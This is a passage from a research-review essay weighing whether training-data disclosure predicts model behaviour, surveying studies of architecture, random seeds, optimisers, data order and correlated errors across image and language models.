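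| Fully connected network | 3.8 million | 1.5% | 39.7% |

These networks all had the same training images and nearly all fitted them, yet the worst median test error is about four times the best. Knowing a network's architecture would clearly improve a prediction of how well it classifies new photographs, so data disclosure fails the first condition for substitution here. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because the vision transformer has over twenty times as many parameters as AllCNN but makes twice as many errors.

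A smaller check on ImageNet gave a similar picture. A residual network with a training error of 15.8% had a test error of 25.2%, while a vision transformer with a training error of 16.6% had a test error of 41.5%. (The two also used different optimisers, so the architecture may not deserve all the blame.)

Repetition is probably part of the reason architecture mattered so much here and so little for Mamba and Llama. The image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same photographs until they had nearly memorised the labels, after which training error was a poor guide to performance on new images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 8 billion tokens from much larger collections and measured text loss on held-out passages. Two models matched on that loss are already about equally good at predicting new text of the same kind. A model trained with many passes through a small dataset, like the one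 in the European Commission's example with 164 passes, may be closer to the image classifiers.

The range of designs is another likely reason. A fully connected network has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes it a poor choice for photographs. Betker's narrower claim already excludes such mismatches. But the vision transformer is a standard modern design, and even without the fully connected networks, median errors range from 9.6% to 32.7%.

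### Earlier evidence from CLIP

The method behind the loss-to-loss curves came from research on image models, where training data had also turned out to explain a puzzling result. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web, coped unusually well with new kinds of image. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set meant to resemble the original, while CLIP models lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

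They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on new images exceeds the usual accuracy of models that do equally well on familiar ones. The two accuracies tend to rise together, so researchers first plot the usual relation and then measure how far a model lies above it. For example, if a classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet normally gets 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that gets 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

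CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways. OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and size didn't explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues considered five other possible explanations: the number of images, the kind of images, learning from captions, the wording of the labels at test time, and CLIP's loss function, which trains a model to match each image to its caption.

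To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained two kinds of model on the same images, one with the captions and the other with the usual class labels. Both followed the same trend, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. In a second experiment, a CLIP model trained on about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the harder test sets. Another model learned first from the images alone, then from class names found by a simple word search in the captions. It reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness.

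Changing the wording of the labels didn't improve effective robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet images with similar loss functions. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. That left the variety of the images as the main cause.

This is a careful piece of elimination, but its subject is again the relation between two scores. The scores themselves depended heavily on the training method. On the 463,622 photographs, models trained on the full captions got 31.5% on ImageNet, while models trained on short phrases made from the class names got 50.5%. A regulator who knew only which images the developer used would have missed that 19-point difference. (Whether the text counts as data or method is debatable, which is a problem for anyone drafting a disclosure form.)

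### Larger models and newer designs

The language-model result has held up in at least one later test. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence", perplexity being another way of expressing loss. They trained transformers with 4 million to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Some had normalisation layers (which rescale the numbers passing through the network) before each main block and others had them after it, a choice that affects how easy a model is to train. On tests such as ARC-Easy, models with equal loss had similar accuracy wherever these layers were placed. The same was true of models with randomised shapes, but the correspondence broke when the data changed.

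The study widens the range of settings more than the range of architectures, since every model was a transformer trained with AdamW. It also used tests on which small models show some ability. Accuracy is generally harder to predict than the loss on correct answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that small changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely.

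A much larger comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with recurrent layers, which work much as state-space models do. They made only a few small changes to the training and ran it for 6 trillion tokens, roughly 700 times as many as in the Mamba and Llama pairs.

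The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer. If both figures refer to the levels Olmo 3 reached after 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid needed about 3.9 trillion tokens to match the loss and about 3.1 trillion to match the MMLU accuracy, so it was probably already ahead on MMLU when it caught up on loss. If both models followed exactly the same curve relating loss to MMLU accuracy, the hybrid would have matched both at the same point in training. With only one pair of models, the difference could be due to noise or the small changes in training, but it suggests that the curves are only roughly shared at this size.

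The scores after pre-training support the same conclusion. The hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU (35.7 against 31.2), but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). A lower loss on web text therefore didn't bring better results on every test. After a further stage of training, the hybrid led in all the main groups of tests, though by then the two models' data differed slightly. The average loss also hides variation within the text. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found that the hybrid's advantage was largest on words such as nouns and verbs and almost vanished on long repeated phrases.

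Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious problem for the shared curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues thought it unlikely that other architectures would change their result much, but they tested only Llama, GPT and Mamba models, none of which was a mixture of experts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a tight relation between pre-training loss and test error, whatever share of its parameters a model uses for each token. On some tasks, though, models that used a smaller share did worse than their loss would suggest, perhaps because they do less computation when they answer.

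*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares models with different numbers of experts but the same number active per token. As experts were added, pre-training loss fell, and accuracy rose steadily on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy stopped improving and sometimes fell. A regulator who assumed that models with equal loss on the same data had equal ability would be fairly accurate about factual recall but could be wrong about reasoning.

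*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) also fills part of the gap on optimisers by comparing Muon and AdamW on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The two versions differed by 0.017 in loss, and their mean accuracy over seven tests was 41.7% and 42.0%. The similar accuracies are weak evidence that the optimisers perform equally well, because models this small are close to guessing on several of the tests.

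The choice of optimiser can also matter in fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), GPT-2 models trained with Muon started well ahead of those trained with AdamW, but the lead largely disappeared after fine-tuning on mathematics and code with the same optimisers. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports little penalty for using different optimisers in the two stages. At 1.2 billion parameters, more use of Muon in fine-tuning generally improved test results, regardless of the pre-training optimiser. The effects seem modest, and "hardly matters" is a fair reading of the evidence on averages so far, but Betker's claim that "nothing else" besides the data matters is too strong.

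### What the comparisons hold fixed

The studies most favourable to the claim compare models at the same score on one measure and then ask how they score on another. For language models, their finding amounts to

L_test ≈ g(L_text)

where the curve g depends mainly on the training data and, for the designs tested, only slightly on architecture, size or optimiser settings. The same restriction appears in theoretical work. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list shared tendencies and representations across models among the signs that such a theory is emerging, but they expect it to describe mainly "coarse aggregate statistics".

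A regulator could at best learn from data disclosure which curve a model is on. The regulator would still need the model's loss to find its place on that curve, and the data don't determine the loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained a shallower Mamba model, with 368 million parameters instead of 421 million, on about the same 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Its text loss was 2.98 instead of 2.90, and its MMLU loss was 3.26 instead of 2.14, so the typical probability of the correct answer was about 4%, down from 12%. Even two models at the same point on the curve match only on average and may get different questions right.

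## Finding the behaviours on which same-data models differ

To find out whether two models with the same score behave alike, researchers have to compare their answers item by item. Two classifiers that each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right can disagree on 0% to 20% of them, depending on how many of their mistakes they share. If the mistakes are independent, only the first is right on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of questions and only the second on another 9%, so they disagree on 18%.

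Raw disagreement also depends on accuracy, since two classifiers that are 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the questions. Cohen's kappa makes a partial correction:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if each gave its usual mix of answers at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two 90% classifiers with independent mistakes agree on 82% of questions. If each answers yes half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.64. This high κ comes entirely from both models usually being right, so κ needs to be read alongside accuracy.

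For models that output probabilities, a common measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give each possible answer. It is 0 when the probabilities match. If the first model gives two answers 90% and 10% and the second gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23.

### Reruns as the baseline

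A developer who trains the same configuration twice will usually get two different models, because the random starting parameters and the order of the training data change with a number called the seed. An architecture report would not predict these differences, so researchers have to check whether models with different designs disagree more than reruns of one design do.

Reruns with different random seeds can disagree on many answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the Pile, with ten seeds for each size. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers peaked at a κ of about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to only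 about 62% of the questions. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-token probabilities across five seeds of the same models. The models first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. They diverged sharply between updates 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, then slowly converged again. Loss fell almost throughout, so for a time the models became less similar even as their predictions improved.

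The larger models converged faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models converged well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more after training than before it. This is a problem for a regulator because names, chemicals and other specific facts often depend on rare words.

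Somewhat larger models also have stable loss but unstable answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed. Scores on HellaSwag and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable.

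*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how random starting parameters and data order affect the loss of a model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together. Most of the spread between reruns would therefore remain even if a developer disclosed every document in the exact order of training.

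This problem is called underspecification, meaning that the data and the usual test score don't single out one model. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, credit D'Amour and colleagues with formalising it in 2020. Van der Wal and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues, as evidence that small random changes in fine-tuning can lead to substantially different results. Later work has extended the point to more language models. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), both starting parameters and data order affect how Google's early transformer BERT performs after fine-tuning, and trained models can retain a recognisable fingerprint of their seed.

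### Changing the optimiser

Cortesi and colleagues measured how far the choice of optimiser moves a model's predictions beyond this baseline. Their models forecast the next day's volatility (how much a price moves) for S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days of volatility. They used four architectures: a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer, and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network). They trained each architecture with SGD, Adam and Muon, using 13 seeds per combination, and compared the forecasts on 564,795 held-out observations.

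Average errors were close. Of the 66 possible comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in error. (That doesn't prove the errors were equal. A separate test could establish that they were within 0.01 of each other, on a scale where most were near 0.58, in 45 cases.)

To compare the forecasts themselves, the team took the difference between two models' forecasts for each observation, squared it, averaged the squares and took the square root. Let W_A be the average distance between reruns with optimiser A, W_B the same for optimiser B, and C the average distance between a model trained with A and one trained with B. The main measure is

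R = C / ((W_A + W_B) / 2)

For the MLP, reruns with Adam were 0.0400 apart, reruns with Muon were 0.0119 apart, and Adam models were 0.0539 from Muon models. Dividing the distance between optimisers by the average rerun distance gives R = 0.0539 / 0.02595, or about 2.1. This slightly overstates the optimiser effect, because Muon's reruns were unusually alike and pulled the average down. A stricter ratio divides by the larger rerun distance, which gives 0.0539 / 0.0400, or about 1.35.

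The team also ran a more tightly controlled experiment. For each architecture they drew three sets of starting parameters and trained every optimiser from each set, with the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models with different optimisers ended up 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as reruns of either optimiser from different starting points. The results for Adam against Muon were:

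| Architecture | 13 seeds: ratio to average rerun distance | 13 seeds: ratio to larger rerun distance | Same start and data order: ratio to larger rerun distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.08 | 1.35 | 7.8 |
| CNN | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| LSTM | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.0 |

The ratio rose to 7.8 because the distance between reruns fell from 0.0400 to 0.0070, while the distance between the Adam and Muon models hardly changed, from 0.0539 to 0.0548. The rerun distance most likely fell because the reruns now shared a data order, though the length of training may have contributed. Each optimiser kept its own tuned step size and weight decay, so the experiment compares optimisers together with their settings.

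In absolute terms, the differences were moderate. In the controlled runs, forecasts from two optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Differences of this size could still affect decisions. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios, two MLPs with nearly the same risk-adjusted return replaced 16.3% and 10.5% of their holdings each day. (That test included years on which the models had trained.)

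Volatility data are also very noisy. A simple linear formula based on weekly, monthly and quarterly averages forecast volatility with a lower mean error than any of the neural networks. When data are this noisy, many different functions fit them about equally well, so the optimiser has more influence on which one a network learns. Cortesi and colleagues contrast this with vision and language, where optimisers often produce visibly different test scores. Language models with equal scores might therefore have fewer hidden differences, but an optimiser that changes the score is still a reason to ask which one the developer used.

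The transformer result is the most relevant to language models, and it shows the smallest effect. Transformers trained with Adam and Muon, the two optimisers a language-model developer is most likely to choose between, made forecasts that differed by about as much as those of ordinary reruns. In the controlled experiment, the distance between a transformer trained with SGD and one trained with Adam was 1.7 times the larger rerun distance. On this evidence, a regulator would learn something from an unusual choice of optimiser, but perhaps little from hearing that a transformer's developer used Muon rather than Adam.

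### Memorising and forgetting

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that, in general, an optimiser biases what a network learns. A neural network's loss has many low points, and optimisers that take different paths can arrive at different ones. If the loss had a single lowest point, a better optimiser would only reach it sooner.

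The examples from Pascanu and colleagues concern forgetting. A small network learned three scrambled versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one after another. It retained the earlier versions better when trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how parameters interact, than with SGD or AdamW. With Shampoo, its internal representation of the images also took up fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution on method, and the examples are too small to show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

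*Optimizer-Model Consistency* provides some related evidence from language models. It hypothesises that Muon makes rote memorisation easier because each of its updates changes a parameter matrix in more independent directions. The experiments used models trained on a mixture of ordinary text and text corrupted until it had no patterns left to learn. With all three optimisers tested, the models memorised the ordinary text much faster than the corrupted text. Muon reached the lowest training loss, which the paper attributes to memorisation. If this holds for large models, a data disclosure could reveal that someone's medical record was in the corpus, but the risk of the model repeating it would depend partly on the optimiser.

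Optimisers can also affect how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), models pre-trained with Adam forgot more when fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam, even though they learned the new task less well. The gap nearly disappeared with moderately sized versions of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* found a smaller effect in models with 1.2 billion parameters. For a given change in the model's outputs, keeping the pre-training optimiser only modestly reduced forgetting of the pre-training data. The size of the effect evidently depends on how the developer fine-tunes.

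### The order of the training data

Two models can learn from the same data in different orders. Mutlu (2026, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*) tested whether the order still matters after a long period of identical training. Each experiment used a pair of small convolutional networks with the same starting weights. One network spent ten passes learning the digits 0 to 4 and then ten learning 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same batches.

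Across 20 pairs, the two orders ended with average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%. The average gap within a pair was about 0.25 percentage points, but the two networks disagreed on 2.7% of images. Their error rates add up to about 2.9%, so this is close to the most they could disagree. If both figures cover the same images, they hardly ever made the same mistake. In a longer experiment with five pairs, disagreement was still 2.9% after 50,000 shared updates.

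Mutlu compares networks only within pairs, so it isn't clear whether 2.7% is more than ordinary reruns would produce. MNIST is also an easy task, and few developers would teach half the digits first. Still, a list of datasets would have been identical for both networks. A data disclosure that also gave the order of the training stages could remedy this.

One of Mutlu's further tests changed the architecture by replacing ReLU, a function that turns every negative signal inside the network into zero, with LeakyReLU, which lets a small part of the negative signal through. After 50,000 shared updates at the same step size, average disagreement was 1.4% with LeakyReLU and 2.6% with ReLU. With five pairs this is only suggestive, but a minor detail of the architecture may determine how long the effects of data order last.

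### Abilities that architecture limits

Some differences between architectures don't depend on chance or noisy data at all. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a model with a fixed-size memory, such as a state-space model, cannot reliably copy text beyond a certain length. The argument is a matter of counting. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b possible states, while a vocabulary of D tokens makes D^L different strings of length L. When there are more strings than states, some strings leave the model in the same state. It will then produce the same copy for all of them, and at most one can be right. For random strings,

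error rate > 1 − 2^b / D^L

A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. One random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 15.6 bits, so the memory can hold at most about 2,050 random tokens, whatever data the model was trained on. Ordinary prose is more predictable, so a model may be able to compress it and store more tokens of it.

A transformer avoids this problem by keeping every earlier token available, so its memory grows with the input. To copy a passage, it can search the original for the last few tokens it wrote and output whatever came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers can do this for very long strings, as long as no short sequence occurs twice.

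They also compared finished Pythia transformers and Mamba models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. This is almost exactly the first pair in Betker's proposed bet. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower loss for their size. They then gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model once the book had 70 or more entries.

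The smallest transformer was also much better than the largest Mamba model at copying passages of ordinary text, even though the larger Mamba models had, in principle, enough memory to store the passages. A model can therefore learn to do much less than its memory would allow. Betker might still win the bet, because it concerns average responses. But the shared dataset is a poor guide to whether a model can find one entry in a long document.

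Transformers have weaknesses too, and Merrill and colleagues discuss one of them, state tracking. This means following a series of changes, as in the game where someone shuffles cups and the player has to say where the ball is. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track state in sequences of every length. Mamba has the same limitation. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid can track state because the team modified them so they can swap stored values.

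In small-scale tests, a purely recurrent model of this kind tracked long series of changes almost perfectly, while a transformer quickly failed. The results reversed when the models had to look up an item in a long list. On a third task, which required tracking several changing positions and then looking up the item at one of them, only the hybrid remained reliable as the problems grew longer.

The conjecture and the set-up both limit how far this theory applies to deployed models. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that the Olmo Hybrid analysis doesn't let models write out intermediate steps, as many now do before answering. Writing out these steps can help a transformer overcome the limitation. The paper also proves limits on transformers without relying on an unproven conjecture.

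### What hybrid designs changed

Hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers, moved from experiments into some large models in 2025 and 2026. Merrill and colleagues list several, including Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, and note that developers have trained hybrids on as many as 36 trillion tokens. A regulator needs to know whether these designs give every model the same abilities, which would make architecture matter less.

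Hybrid models remove some of the state-space model's weakness in recall. *Retrievit* (2026) trained different architectures under the same conditions to find a short sequence in a text and return what followed it. Giving Mamba, a state-space model, a larger memory helped, but even the largest version did worse than a standard transformer. Hybrids that alternated attention and state-space layers learned from fewer examples than models with only one kind, provided that attention layers came often enough. A transformer without information about token positions learned as slowly as the state-space models, so knowing only that a model is a transformer isn't enough to predict how quickly it will learn this task.

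Hybrids also behave differently on long inputs. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) trained its models on passages of up to 8,000 tokens, then tested whether they could find a sentence hidden in a longer text. The transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond 8,000 tokens, while the hybrids still did well up to about 12,000.

Olmo Hybrid and the Olmo 3 transformer, whose training data were largely the same, give a larger example. Merrill and colleagues tested both on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs:

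| Model | Method for handling longer inputs | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The transformer is better on short inputs and the hybrid on long ones. Merrill and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the two models in that comparison use different methods for handling long inputs. With the same method, the gain is 6.0 points. The remaining 8.1 points come from removing the transformer-style position markers late in training, a step that a list of datasets would not show.

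A model's loss wouldn't reliably reveal these differences either. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compares models that differ only in their core layers. Those that predicted long texts better also tended to do better on common-sense questions, but the link between prediction and memory recall was weaker. The loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues are therefore more useful for knowledge and common sense than for recall.

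Hybrids have thus made simple labels less informative, so the details matter more. A regulator can't tell how well a "hybrid" model retrieves information without knowing how many attention layers it has and how the developer arranged them.

### When theory predicts agreement

Despite these exceptions, separately trained models often do agree, and there is now a theory of when they should. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider models that predict numbers. They define disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and relate it to mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between a prediction and the true value:

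D(f₁, f₂) = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(average of f₁ and f₂))

Two models disagree only to the extent that averaging their predictions would reduce the error. For example, if the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4. Their average has no error, so D = 2 × (4 + 4 − 0) = 16, which equals (12 − 8)². If both predict 8, averaging them doesn't reduce the error, and D is 0.

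The next step is to limit how much averaging could help. Take two networks with n internal units each. Someone could place them side by side and average their outputs, which makes a single network with 2n units. The average therefore can't do better than the best possible network of size 2n. If R(n) is the lowest error that any network of size n can reach, and both models come within ε of it, then

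D ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

The formula guarantees close agreement if both models learn from the same data distribution, both are close to the lowest possible error for their size, and doubling the size would reduce that error only slightly. For example, if the lowest possible error is 0.300 at size n and 0.299 at size 2n, and both models are within 0.001 of the lowest error for size n, then D is at most 0.008. The root-mean-square difference between their predictions is then at most about 0.09.

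These conditions make Betker's "enough weights and training time" more precise. They are loose in some ways. The two developers don't need the same dataset, only independent samples from the same source. The networks may have different internal connections, and the optimiser doesn't matter as long as it gets close enough to the lowest error the models' size allows. The models don't even have to be accurate, since two models near that limit will also agree on their mistakes.

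But the curve has to be very flat. Cortesi and colleagues' MLPs trained with Adam and Muon were 0.0539 apart, which squares to about 0.0029. By the first formula, averaging two such models would lower the mean squared error by about 0.0007, or less than 0.2%. So the differences in that study are compatible with an improvement too small for most developers to care about.

Agreement may also improve slowly with size. Eaton and colleagues note that the reducible part of a model's error often falls in proportion to n^−γ, where n is the model's size and γ is typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. If both models stay at the best error for their size, making them ten times larger lowers the limit on D by 68% when γ is 0.5, but only by 11% when it is 0.05. This fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models converge more, but it doesn't guarantee that models of any particular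 size are close.

To use the result, a regulator would need to know how large the models are, how close their error is to the lowest possible for their size, and how much a larger network would reduce that error, none of which training data disclosure provides. The results cover squared error and similar losses, and the proof for neural networks covers a simple feed-forward type, so applying them to a modern language model takes some extrapolation.

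D is also an average over ordinary inputs, so two models whose predictions differ by 1 on one input in a hundred, and match on the rest, have a D of 0.01. Long phone books are rare in ordinary text, so a transformer and a state-space model could have a very small D and still give different answers whenever a user pastes one in.

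## What the similarity of commercial models does and does not show

The experiments so far compared models whose training data the researchers knew. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell which commercial models were trained on the same data. They can still compare the models' answers, and several studies have found that models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Shared data could explain this, since the large developers all draw heavily on the public web, but there could be other causes, and these studies can't separate them.

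### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three samples: 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The leaderboards use multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the team looked only at questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers.

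Helm's questions have three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the team knew of no public link between them. Shared web text probably doesn't explain that figure, given how often reruns on identical data disagree, but one model may derive from the other.

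The team then estimated which characteristics went with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture was often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points and accuracy mattered more. Predicted agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

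None of these factors measures shared training data. The architecture effect may partly reflect shared data, because a company that fine-tunes a published model keeps both the model's architecture and what it learned in pre-training.

### A comparison that includes Mamba

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CAPA, written κ_p. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates observed and expected agreement from the models' probabilities. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each draws one at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If both models give the right answer an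 average probability of 60% and every question has four options, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 3, or about 0.41. If observed agreement is 0.55, κ_p is about 0.23.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared models from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training to follow users' requests, than among base models, which have had only pre-training. They suggest that the tuned models may have learned from similar instruction datasets.

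They also compared a Mamba model and a transformer from the same family, Falcon3, with transformers from Meta and Mistral:

| Pair | κ_p, base models | κ_p, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
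| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons were the most alike despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. However, the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer was closer to Llama and Mistral than to the Falcon Mamba. Its similarity score was also more than twice the Mamba's in all four comparisons with outside models. Architecture therefore seems to contribute, although the two Falcons may also have differed in data and accuracy.

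### Correlated estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. These figures changed little when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters.

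Part of the correlation arises because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who said 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. If each added independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points to those forecasts, and half the outcomes were yes, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and the noise 0.04. The correlation would still be 0.25 / 0.29, or about 0.86. A fair comparison with people would need individual human forecasts on the same questions.

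Spiro infers from one result that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Across five topics, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of Metaculus users before ChatGPT's release. The inference is plausible, but with only five topics the correlation narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

Evidence from smaller models gives less support to the data explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' rough numerical estimates and found an average error correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or about 0.65 when extreme items counted for less. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. If shared data caused the errors, models from the same family should make more similar errors, unless the data of different families overlap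 so much that family makes little difference.

### How much agreement to expect

Two unconnected models can agree often because some questions are easier than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. The models will be right or wrong together on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. Each has an overall accuracy of 50%, so a baseline calculated from accuracy alone would put that figure at 50%.

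*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards after adding question difficulty to the baseline. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had checked for the effect of difficulty by comparing similarity on easier and harder questions, and found little difference.

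Difficulty can also hide real similarity, because researchers have to estimate how hard a question is from the models' own mistakes. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the affected questions just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

The same pattern appeared among 57 simpler models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and logistic regressions. The random forests' similarity to one another became visible only when the comparison included the other types. All 57 models were trained on the same data, so model type better explains the random forests' extra similarity.

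A similar problem affects studies of free writing. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because responses to the same prompt were so alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed the main similarity threshold. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In the new sample, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

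### Recognisable styles

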